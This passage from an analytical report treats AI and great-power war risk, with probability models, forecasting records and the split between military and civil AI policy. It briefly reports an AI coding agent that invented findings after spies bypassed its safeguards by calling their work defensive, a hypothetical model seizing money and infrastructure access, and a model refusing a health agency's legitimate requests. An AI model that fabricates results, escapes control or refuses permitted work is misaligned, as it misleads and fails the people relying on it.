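As the earlier example showed, ignoring a common cause of two events overstates the chance that at least one will happen but understates the chance that both will. A proxy war becomes a great-power war only if both involvement and escalation occur, and the erosion of norms makes both more likely. The formula can therefore understate the risk even if an analyst has estimated each factor correctly on average.

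### Why multiplying averages understates the risk

A simple example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. In it, racing between two great powers is equally likely to be high or low this decade, and war happens only if a crisis occurs and then escalates.

| | Racing is high | Racing is low |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this state | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a crisis | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a crisis escalates to war | 0.2 | 0.05 |
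| Chance of war in this state | 4% | 0.25% |

Suppose one team studies crises and another studies escalation. Each reports an average probability of 0.125, halfway between 0.2 and 0.05. Multiplying the two averages gives a 1.56 per cent chance of war. The correct figure is the average of the two numbers in the bottom row, 2.13 per cent, which is about a third higher.

Each team is right about its own subject. The gap arises because crises mostly happen when racing is high, which is also when they are most likely to escalate. Of every 1,000 such decades, 125 would have a crisis. Racing would be high in 100 of those 125, or four out of five, but the escalation team's average gives equal weight to high and low racing.

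The gap depends on how strongly racing affects both steps. If racing affected only crises, and the chance of escalation were 0.125 either way, multiplying the averages would give the right answer. If a third step depended on racing in the same way, multiplying the averages would give 0.20 per cent when the correct figure was 0.41 per cent. The correct figure would then be about twice the estimate, rather than about a third higher as it is with two steps.

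A common cause can also work in the opposite direction, making crises more likely but escalation less likely. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that great powers deeply involved in a proxy war may take more care to keep their role deniable, which makes a direct clash less likely. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its conflict with the West became much more dangerous only when it sent in its own army in 2022. If the chances of a crisis and of escalation were 0.2 and 0.05 in one state of the world, and 0.05 and 0.2 in the other, the true risk would be 1 per cent, and multiplying the averages would overstate it.

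### A policy that slows racing but raises the risk of war

Suppose a government proposes export controls that would cut the chance of high racing from 0.5 to 0.4. A team that studies only racing would calculate the new risk of war as 0.4 × 4 per cent plus 0.6 × 0.25 per cent, or 1.75 per cent. The policy seems to reduce that risk by nearly a fifth.

But the controls also make the rival more afraid of falling behind, and the chance that a crisis escalates rises by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.25 when racing is high and from 0.05 to 0.0625 when it is low. The risk is then 1.75 per cent × 1.25, or 2.19 per cent, slightly more than the 2.13 per cent without the policy.

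Multiplying the averages would make the risk of war appear to fall when it actually rises. The average chance of a crisis falls to 0.11, while the average chance of escalation rises only to 0.1375, so their product falls from 1.56 to 1.51 per cent. The analysts would therefore recommend a policy that makes war more likely.

A small change in the assumptions would reverse the result. The table shows how much the policy could raise the chance of escalation before it did more harm than good.

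| Chance of high racing under the policy | Largest tolerable rise in the chance of escalation |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 55% |

Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to say which side of the line a real policy falls on. The table can still improve the debate among ministers, because it shows that those who favour the controls have to explain why they expect either a large effect on racing or a small effect on the rival's fears.

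### Bayesian networks

The general form of this calculation is a Bayesian network. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain factor and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. In the example, arrows run from racing to crisis and from both racing and crisis to war, and the probability of any complete story is

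P(racing) × P(crisis | racing) × P(war | crisis, racing)

where the vertical bar means "given". Software adds up the stories that end in war.

Analysts can also use the network to update their estimates when new evidence arrives. If a crisis breaks out, the chance that racing is high rises from 50 to 80 per cent, because most crises happen when racing is high. The chance that this crisis ends in war is then 0.8 × 0.2 plus 0.2 × 0.05, or 17 per cent, rather than the 12.5 per cent average that the escalation team reported.

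An analyst can add economic competition in the same way. A node for chip controls would have one arrow to racing and another to the rival's fear of being cut off, which would have its own arrow to escalation. The map of interactions between racing, escalation and economic competition could serve as a first draft of such a network. Drawing the arrows is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because a missing arrow is a claim that one thing has no direct effect on another, which colleagues can challenge.

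The network also reduces the number of guesses needed. Ten factors that are each either present or absent have 1,024 possible combinations. If no factor has more than two direct causes, the analyst needs at most 40 probabilities, which is still a lot for experts to estimate when they have never seen a great-power war.

Arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, which is a problem because wars also speed up racing. Modellers handle this by copying the network for each year, so that a war this year affects racing next year. But every copy carries forward the errors in the earlier ones, so a forecast for ten years ahead may depend mostly on untested assumptions about feedback.

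### What newspapers can measure

Newspapers are one possible source of data for a network. Caldara and Iacoviello's geopolitical risk index tracks the share of articles about wars, terrorism and international tension. It uses ten American, British and Canadian newspapers from 1985 and three American ones from 1900. Its largest jumps came at the start of the two world wars and the Korean War, and after Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

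The index works well for detecting what worries people and for tracing the economic effects. In data on 26 countries since 1900, a large rise in a country's own index (one standard deviation) was associated with a higher chance of an economic disaster beginning there that year, up from about 2 to 9 per cent.

The index is much less useful for predicting great-power war. Caldara and Iacoviello find that the First World War came largely as a surprise, with few articles about threats beforehand. Such articles did increase before the Second World War, but they also jumped during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully, and even then people didn't understand how dangerous the crisis was. The index may also miss changes that unfold over years, such as the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and a slow shift in the balance of AI capability could be another.

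The keyword search makes errors too. To reduce them, Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, had a language model read each article and score its geopolitical risk. They report that 21 per cent of the articles counted by the older index weren't about geopolitical risk, and that 2.6 per cent of those it left out were. Because the older index leaves out most articles, it missed almost as many relevant ones as it found. Of every 1,000 articles, it picked 33, of which about 26 were relevant, and missed about 25 other relevant ones.

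With the language model, the share of wrongly included articles fell to 13.3 per cent. Iacoviello and Tong also report that only 0.9 per cent of the articles that an initial keyword filter removed were relevant, but this figure excludes relevant articles that the model itself missed. In a separate check of 1,050 articles, the model gave a score of zero to another 4.4 per cent that a human reader thought relevant. Scoring the whole archive since 1960 cost about $450. The model's scores are harder to inspect than a list of keywords, because nobody can fully trace why it gave an article 0.4 instead of 0.6.

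The newer index is more useful for a combined assessment because it separates kinds of events. The older one put sanctions and troop movements in the same category, but Iacoviello and Tong's data page *AI-GPR Index* (2026) has separate monthly series for sanctions, military conflict and nuclear threats, and for pairs of countries. An analyst could check whether reports of American sanctions on China tend to come before reports of military tension between the two. Such a pattern wouldn't prove that the sanctions caused the tension, since a dispute over Taiwan could lead to both.

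Both indices measure attention, which can change when the danger doesn't. After September 2001 the older index settled at a higher level, and Caldara and Iacoviello can't say how much of the rise reflected greater risk and how much reflected greater fear. Neither index measures racing directly, and a secret programme to build AGI would produce no articles until someone leaked it.

### Too few wars to learn from

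Great-power wars are far too rare for their risk to be estimated the way insurers estimate the risk of a house fire, from thousands of cases every year. Suppose there were 40 proxy wars during the Cold War and none led to war between the superpowers. The chance that each would lead to one could have been close to zero, but it could also have been as high as 7 per cent without making that outcome very surprising. Over ten more proxy wars, a 0.1 per cent chance each time would mean about a 1 per cent risk of at least one superpower war, while a 7 per cent chance would mean a risk of more than 50 per cent.

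Even the count of zero depends on how "great power" is defined. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Kempkey and colleagues describe that war as the closest call, but an analyst who considers China to have been a great power then would count it as a smaller war that became a great-power war.

Definitions also affect the other inputs. Studies that Kempkey and colleagues cite for I found that states honoured 23 to 30 per cent of all their alliance obligations in wartime, but about 75 per cent of their specific military commitments. Two analysts could therefore use equally respectable research and choose values for I that differ by a factor of nearly three.

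Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the problem worse. In the earlier example of 1.5 per cent a year, suppose each of the four factors could be half or double the estimate. If all the errors went the same way, the answer could be as low as 0.09 per cent or as high as 24 per cent. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a range of roughly 0.4 to 6 per cent would still be reasonable. Reporting 1.5 per cent on its own would be false precision, which is why Kempkey and colleagues refuse to put numbers on loss of control.

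Some of these errors don't affect comparisons. If every chance of a crisis in the example of export controls were really half as large, the risk would be half as large with or without the policy, and the policy would still raise it by 3 per cent. A government can therefore learn something about a policy without knowing the overall level of risk. But it still needs to know how much the policy changes racing and escalation, because errors in those numbers don't cancel.

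### How well have people forecast AI?

Any estimate for the next decade also depends on how fast AI improves, and forecasters have a poor recent record on that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in October. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

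Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 per cent by September.

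Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. But the median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, which matter more to armed forces than mathematics does. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

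This record should worry anyone who plans to ask superforecasters about AI and war, since they know the most about war but were furthest off about AI. It doesn't follow that they have underestimated the risk of war. Armed forces take years to buy new technology and learn to use it, so AI's military effects may lag behind its capabilities, as its economic effects have. Faster progress could also frighten governments into cooperating. The record also covers only eighteen months, and forecasters who correct for their past errors may overshoot.

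A forecaster who mispredicts a benchmark result finds out within a year or two and can adjust, as Todd did at the end of 2025. A 2 per cent estimate for the chance of a great-power war this decade is much harder to check, because the most likely outcome is no war whether the true chance is 0.2, 2 or 20 per cent.

### Testing policies across many models

When analysts can't agree on a model or its probabilities, they can look for a policy that does fairly well in all the models they take seriously. This is the main idea of decision-making under deep uncertainty, which planners have used for problems such as water supply, where nobody can predict how much rain will fall in 2050.

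Suppose three groups of advisers disagree about the export controls. The first expects them to cut the chance of high racing to 0.4 and raise the chance of escalation by a quarter, as before. The second is more hopeful and expects a cut to 0.3 and a rise of only a tenth. The third thinks the rival will make its own chips, so the chance of high racing stays at 0.5 while escalation still becomes a quarter more likely. The government is also considering a direct line to the rival's leaders, which all three groups think would cut the chance of escalation by a tenth. The table shows the chance of war under each view.

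| Policy | Controls slow racing a little | Controls slow racing a lot | Controls don't slow racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.13% | 2.13% | 2.13% |
| Export controls | 2.19% | 1.51% | 2.66% |
| Direct line | 1.91% | 1.91% | 1.91% |
| Both | 1.97% | 1.36% | 2.39% |

The direct line reduces the risk whichever group is right, so the government can set it up without settling the dispute. If the line turned out to be useless, the risk would be the same as without it.

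Whether to add the controls depends on what the government wants to avoid. One rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result available under the same view. The direct line alone has a maximum regret of 0.55 percentage points, which occurs if controls would have slowed racing a lot. Doing both has a maximum regret of 0.48 points, so a government following this rule would do both. But a government that refused any chance of raising the risk above today's level would choose the line alone, because doing both raises the risk to 2.39 per cent if the controls don't slow racing.

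Real studies use software to run thousands of combinations of assumptions and search for the conditions in which each policy fails. In this case the search would identify the effect of the controls on racing as the main uncertainty, so the government should spend its research money on that. For example, it could find out how many chips the rival can make at home and how many it smuggles in. It could also introduce the controls for two years and decide in advance to lift them if the rival's own chip output passed a certain level.

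The method has its own weaknesses. Someone still has to decide which models to include, and a far-fetched one can determine the result if the government cares only about the worst case. A policy can also look safe in every column and still fail if all the models share a mistake. The table above, for instance, counts only war. Chinese cyberattacks on American data centres are a more likely response to tighter chip controls, but none of the table's twelve figures would change if these attacks became ten times as common.

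## Where does the line between military and civil AI policy break down?

A Chinese cyberattack on American data centres would be a hostile act by a state against private property, and the attackers might well use commercial AI to carry it out. Governments regulate civil AI in one set of laws and forums and discuss military AI in another, so it is hard to say which AI rules would apply. The line between the two is fairly clear on paper, but it breaks down in practice because armies and spies use the same models as everyone else, and the companies that sell those models set limits that governments have not. Civil rules also leave out some of the largest dangers, and lessons from one field often don't reach the other.

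### How civil AI law leaves out the armed forces

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on a system's purpose rather than its technology, so whether the Act covers a program can change from one customer to the next. The table shows how this works for software that steers drones.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
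|---|---|
| A company sells the software only to armies | No |
| The company sells it to armies and farmers | Yes, to the company, but not to the armies' own use |
| An army buys the farmers' version and uses it to find targets | Not to the army's use |
| An army lends its version to firefighters | Yes, even if the loan is temporary |

Because the exclusion covers "national security", it extends well beyond the armed forces. The Act tightly restricts police who want to scan the faces of people walking by. An intelligence service that did the same purely for national security would fall outside the Act, although national law and human rights law would still apply.

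The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all. The exemption for national security is weaker. A country doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

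### A UN panel on non-military AI

The United Nations has divided the subject in the same way. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe AI outside the military domain, without a vote. That December it adopted one on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civil AI. A scientific panel of 40 experts writes a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and all member states can discuss that report and compare their policies at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel says that the panel's work is limited to "the non-military domain" and that neither body can make or enforce rules.

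The panel has some freedom to decide where the non-military domain ends, since it can write extra briefs on topics it chooses and its findings don't need UN approval. It could certainly write about criminals who use AI to hack into hospitals, but it is less clear whether it could write about a foreign intelligence service doing the same.

### Summits and votes on military AI

Governments discuss military AI mainly at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in the UN General Assembly and at weapons talks in Geneva. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits in 2023, and each summit produced a legally non-binding statement of principles.

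| Summit | Countries that endorsed the statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The later statements were more detailed than the first, which may explain some of the lost support. But principles for military AI will have little effect on the competition between the two leading AI powers when neither endorses them.

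The General Assembly has also voted repeatedly on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. It called for work on the problem by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 a year later. In 2025 the United States, which had supported both resolutions, joined Russia in voting against a new one, though 163 states still supported it (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions are only recommendations, so a state that voted yes can still build the weapons.

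### The November 2026 weapons conference

States can write binding rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons only if none of its 128 parties objects. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. Many hoped that states would agree to negotiate a treaty at the review conference in November 2026.

*UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting, says that more than 100 states wanted new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted governments to negotiate a treaty within a year. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Early on Saturday morning, the delegates agreed to "elaborate, by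 consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. The *Guardian* emphasises Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blame the United States. Either country could have stopped the talks alone, but consensus is difficult even without a determined opponent. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, they would all agree only 28 per cent of the time.

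Supporters could write a treaty somewhere else, as governments did for landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one.

Four days after the conference, a UN committee voted on a draft resolution about civil AI that Russia had introduced. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft supported the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civil AI could help countries develop. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and the EU thought it was a premature attempt to influence another UN process.

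Russia promoted UN discussion of civil AI within days of blocking treaty negotiations on AI weapons. If governments had handled both issues in one forum, Russia's opponents could have offered to support the civil AI draft in return for concessions on weapons. Russia could also have used the link to delay both.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even without a treaty on autonomous weapons, armies must obey the general laws of war, such as the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Any stricter limit has to come from national rules or from the companies that supply the technology. In 2026 Anthropic's attempt to keep such a limit led to a public dispute with the Pentagon.

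The facts come mostly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, versions of the models for national security work. That July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and take part in offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

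In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on killing without human control and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

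Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

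Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

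The formal label followed on 3 March, under two laws. Congress passed one of them in 2010 because it worried that global technology suppliers left the Pentagon open to attack. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the senior Pentagon official who had written the case for the label, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

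### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because it was challenging labels under two laws.

| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the label | 8 April: left the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the label was unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
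| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The early rulings conflicted. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the Washington judges, who weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

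In August Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case for Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic had shown that it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. In mid-March Michael had warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

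A week later Michael announced that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The label under the second law was still in force, though the announcement sounded like defiance of the judgment.

On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the government's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also worried that overly constrained models could shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether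 Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The fear about future versions is partly reasonable. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one, and no test can reveal everything the new model might do. But the same is true of the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the Pentagon was testing as replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The judges' actual disagreement was about whether Anthropic's conduct made it less trustworthy than those companies. Its refusal is weak evidence that it is, since a company planning to sabotage its customer would have little reason to argue openly over the contract first.

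Because the two rulings concern different laws, both can stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and defence work, while the August judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors' other business with Anthropic. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, arguing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

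### A commercial coding agent used for espionage

Anthropic could argue with the Pentagon over the Pentagon's use of Claude, but it had no such chance with a group of spies who used its commercial coding agent in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the spying campaign, which Anthropic detected in September and made public in November. The company attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

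The group targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a few. It hid its purpose by telling the agent the work was defensive. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The agent also exaggerated and invented some findings, so the spies had to check its results.

The case fits neither military nor civil policy, because the product was civil but the user was working for a state. A law such as the AI Act can require a developer to look for ways people could misuse its model, but foreign spies won't obey European law or Anthropic's terms of use. The Geneva talks are about weapons, and a coding agent isn't one. That left a private company to discover a foreign intelligence operation, decide which government was behind it, and choose how much to disclose.

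### One model for civil and military customers

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 as a tool for defensive cybersecurity, and within weeks it had become a military asset. Judge Lin's order cites news reports from around the time of the announcement that NASA, a civilian agency, and the National Security Agency, a spy agency within the Pentagon, had both begun to deploy it. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. In June, when the US government restricted foreign access, Mythos was one of the two models that went offline for everyone.

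When military and civilian customers use the same model, a rule meant for one group can affect the other. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards make sense for the general public. Claude refused some of the agency's requests, even though its officials had a legitimate need. Anthropic and its partners solved the problem by adjusting the agency's access.

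The February orders extended the effects of a dispute over weapons and surveillance to civil agencies. The Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing finance regulator all moved to stop using Claude, though none of them planned to use it in weapons. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect.

Separate versions such as Claude Gov reduce the problem, because a developer can remove a safeguard for soldiers and keep it for everyone else. But versions built from the same underlying model will probably share many weaknesses, so a method of manipulating one may work on another.

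### Companies set terms for armies

The Pentagon's supporters object that a company shouldn't decide how an army fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, argues that the August judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An army that has built its planning around one model has reason to worry about the supplier's demands in the next contract.

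In this case, though, Anthropic had little control. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so the limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. Michael's stronger complaint was that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. A commander who needed an answer in minutes could hardly accept that. But the Pentagon could have asked for exceptions agreed in advance, or bought another model.

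That last option also weakens company limits. Suppose five companies have models good enough to guide an autonomous weapon, and four will accept any lawful use. The fifth company's refusal changes who gets the contract, but the army still gets its weapon. A refusal has more effect when one model is clearly the best. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace it, which suggests the refusal caused real inconvenience for a while.

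A contract that allows "all lawful uses" restricts an army's AI only as far as the law does. If governments had agreed in Geneva to ban certain autonomous weapons, such a contract would have ruled them out for any country that joined the ban. Without that ban, the limits on an army's AI can depend on which company it buys from, and can end with the contract.

### Dangers that fall between the rules

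Simulated crises have shown that a commercial model may give different advice about nuclear weapons each time someone asks. If a defence ministry bought such a model to advise its generals, the AI Act wouldn't cover that use because it is military, and the Geneva talks probably wouldn't cover it because an adviser isn't a weapon. The table compares this danger with others.

| Danger | EU AI Act | UN scientific panel | Geneva weapons talks |
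|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a coding agent to attack a hospital | Covers the developer | Yes | No |
| A state's spies use the same agent | Covers the developer, not the spies | Unclear | No |
| A drone selects and attacks its own targets | No | No | Yes |
| A model advises a general in a nuclear crisis | Not the general's use | No | Probably not |
| Chip controls make a rival fear falling behind | No | Economic effects, perhaps | No |

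The last two rows are among the most likely to matter for a war between great powers, and they have the least coverage. The General Assembly's resolution on military AI is broad enough to include AI advisers, but it creates no duties. Chip controls belong to trade policy, so none of the three forums is responsible for assessing how they affect the risk of war.

Nobody has reliable estimates of these risks, so it is uncertain whether they are the largest from AI. But a nuclear war could kill more people than almost anything the civil rules cover, and a regulator who ranked AI's dangers using only the risks in those rules would omit it.

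### Evidence that stays on one side

Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign because it happened on the company's commercial service. It has much less chance of noticing a problem in military use. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the requests. If Claude invented a finding in an intelligence report, as the coding agent did for the spies, Anthropic would learn about it only if the Pentagon told the company. Otherwise, the fault could remain in the next civil version too.

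Secrecy explains much of this, but evidence does sometimes pass between military and civil policy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 study by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of one of the country's intelligence agencies. In it, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it over 18 months, at a cost of about £65 per full attempt. In November a Microsoft executive told the UN Security Council that the median time between the discovery of a security flaw and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, EconoTimes reports. The scientific panel can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the same governments vote on autonomous weapons.

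In most of these examples, people who work on security receive evidence about civil models. Much less evidence about military use reaches people who work on civil policy. Many details of the Pentagon's terms for using Claude became public only because Anthropic sued. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission, but an army that sees the same model fail doesn't have to.

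## What are the reasons for keeping military and civil AI policy apart?

Governments have good reasons to separate military from civil AI policy, even though an army that sees a model fail can then keep the failure to itself. Rival states can agree on one narrow question more easily than on AI as a whole. Armed forces already have their own body of law, and civil talks would slow down if every delegation had military secrets to protect. Defence ministries might also use a merged policy to weaken civil regulation. These are mostly reasons not to put both kinds of AI under one set of rules, and are much weaker reasons not to study the risks together.

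### Narrow agreements between rivals

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't have to define AI, accept inspectors or settle their dispute over chips, and neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. A broader agreement would have been harder. For example, if two governments have a 60 per cent chance of agreeing on nuclear launch and an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing on chip exports, they have a 12 per cent chance of a deal that requires both.

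The United States and China took a similar approach in 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since May 2024. In September they added a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

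Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that this agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its controls to cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. If the two leaders had insisted on settling the chip disputes first, they would probably have agreed on nothing.

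The agreement may not require much, though. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" but also of major operations, and an agreement covering only major operations would leave out most individual strikes. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Human involvement can also mean very little. The Iran campaign averaged 340 targets a day, and an officer who had to approve that many in a 12-hour shift would have about two minutes for each.

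Negotiating military and civil AI policy separately can also prevent a deal. Suppose a strict pledge on military AI would benefit the United States by 3 units and harm China by 1, while looser chip controls would benefit China by 3 and harm the United States by 1. China would reject the pledge alone and the United States would reject looser controls alone, but each would gain 2 from accepting both.

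### Test methods and a hotline

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the American and Chinese plans as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that help rivals see what the other side is doing and talk before an accident escalates. A week before the summit, Bessent said the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither step limits what a country can build, and Lonergan notes that the plans include no verification or enforcement. Governments can therefore easily accept or abandon them.

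China has left hotlines unanswered during earlier crises. It didn't take American calls after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried a telephone link built for such crises. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that the Chinese army didn't connect the call. A security dispute has also interrupted talks on a civil subject, when Beijing suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

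A narrow subject can also include both military and civil AI. Lawfare describes two hypothetical uses for an AI hotline. In one, an American military system malfunctions and Washington wants Beijing to know that the system's behaviour is unintended. In the other, a civilian laboratory's model starts gathering money and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and officials have only minutes to respond. If there were separate military and civil hotlines, they could waste some of those minutes deciding which to use.

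Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends limiting talks to a few well-defined technical risks, such as models that help people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Those risks involve both military and civil AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that even the first dialogue of 2026 took place within trade talks. The American and Chinese experience is a good reason to keep agendas short, but not to split them into military and civil ones.

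### The laws of war already apply

Civil safety rules suit weapons badly because civil regulators assess whether a product could injure someone, which weapons are designed to do. The laws of war are a better fit. They require an army, whatever technology it uses, to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

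States can also ban particular weapons. *AI and Arms Control* considers a ban on all military AI probably infeasible, but cites the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a success. States agreed to that ban in 1995, under the same convention whose members failed to agree on autonomous weapons in November 2026. States would have had much more trouble agreeing on a treaty covering all lasers, because lasers are also used to scan groceries and correct eyesight.

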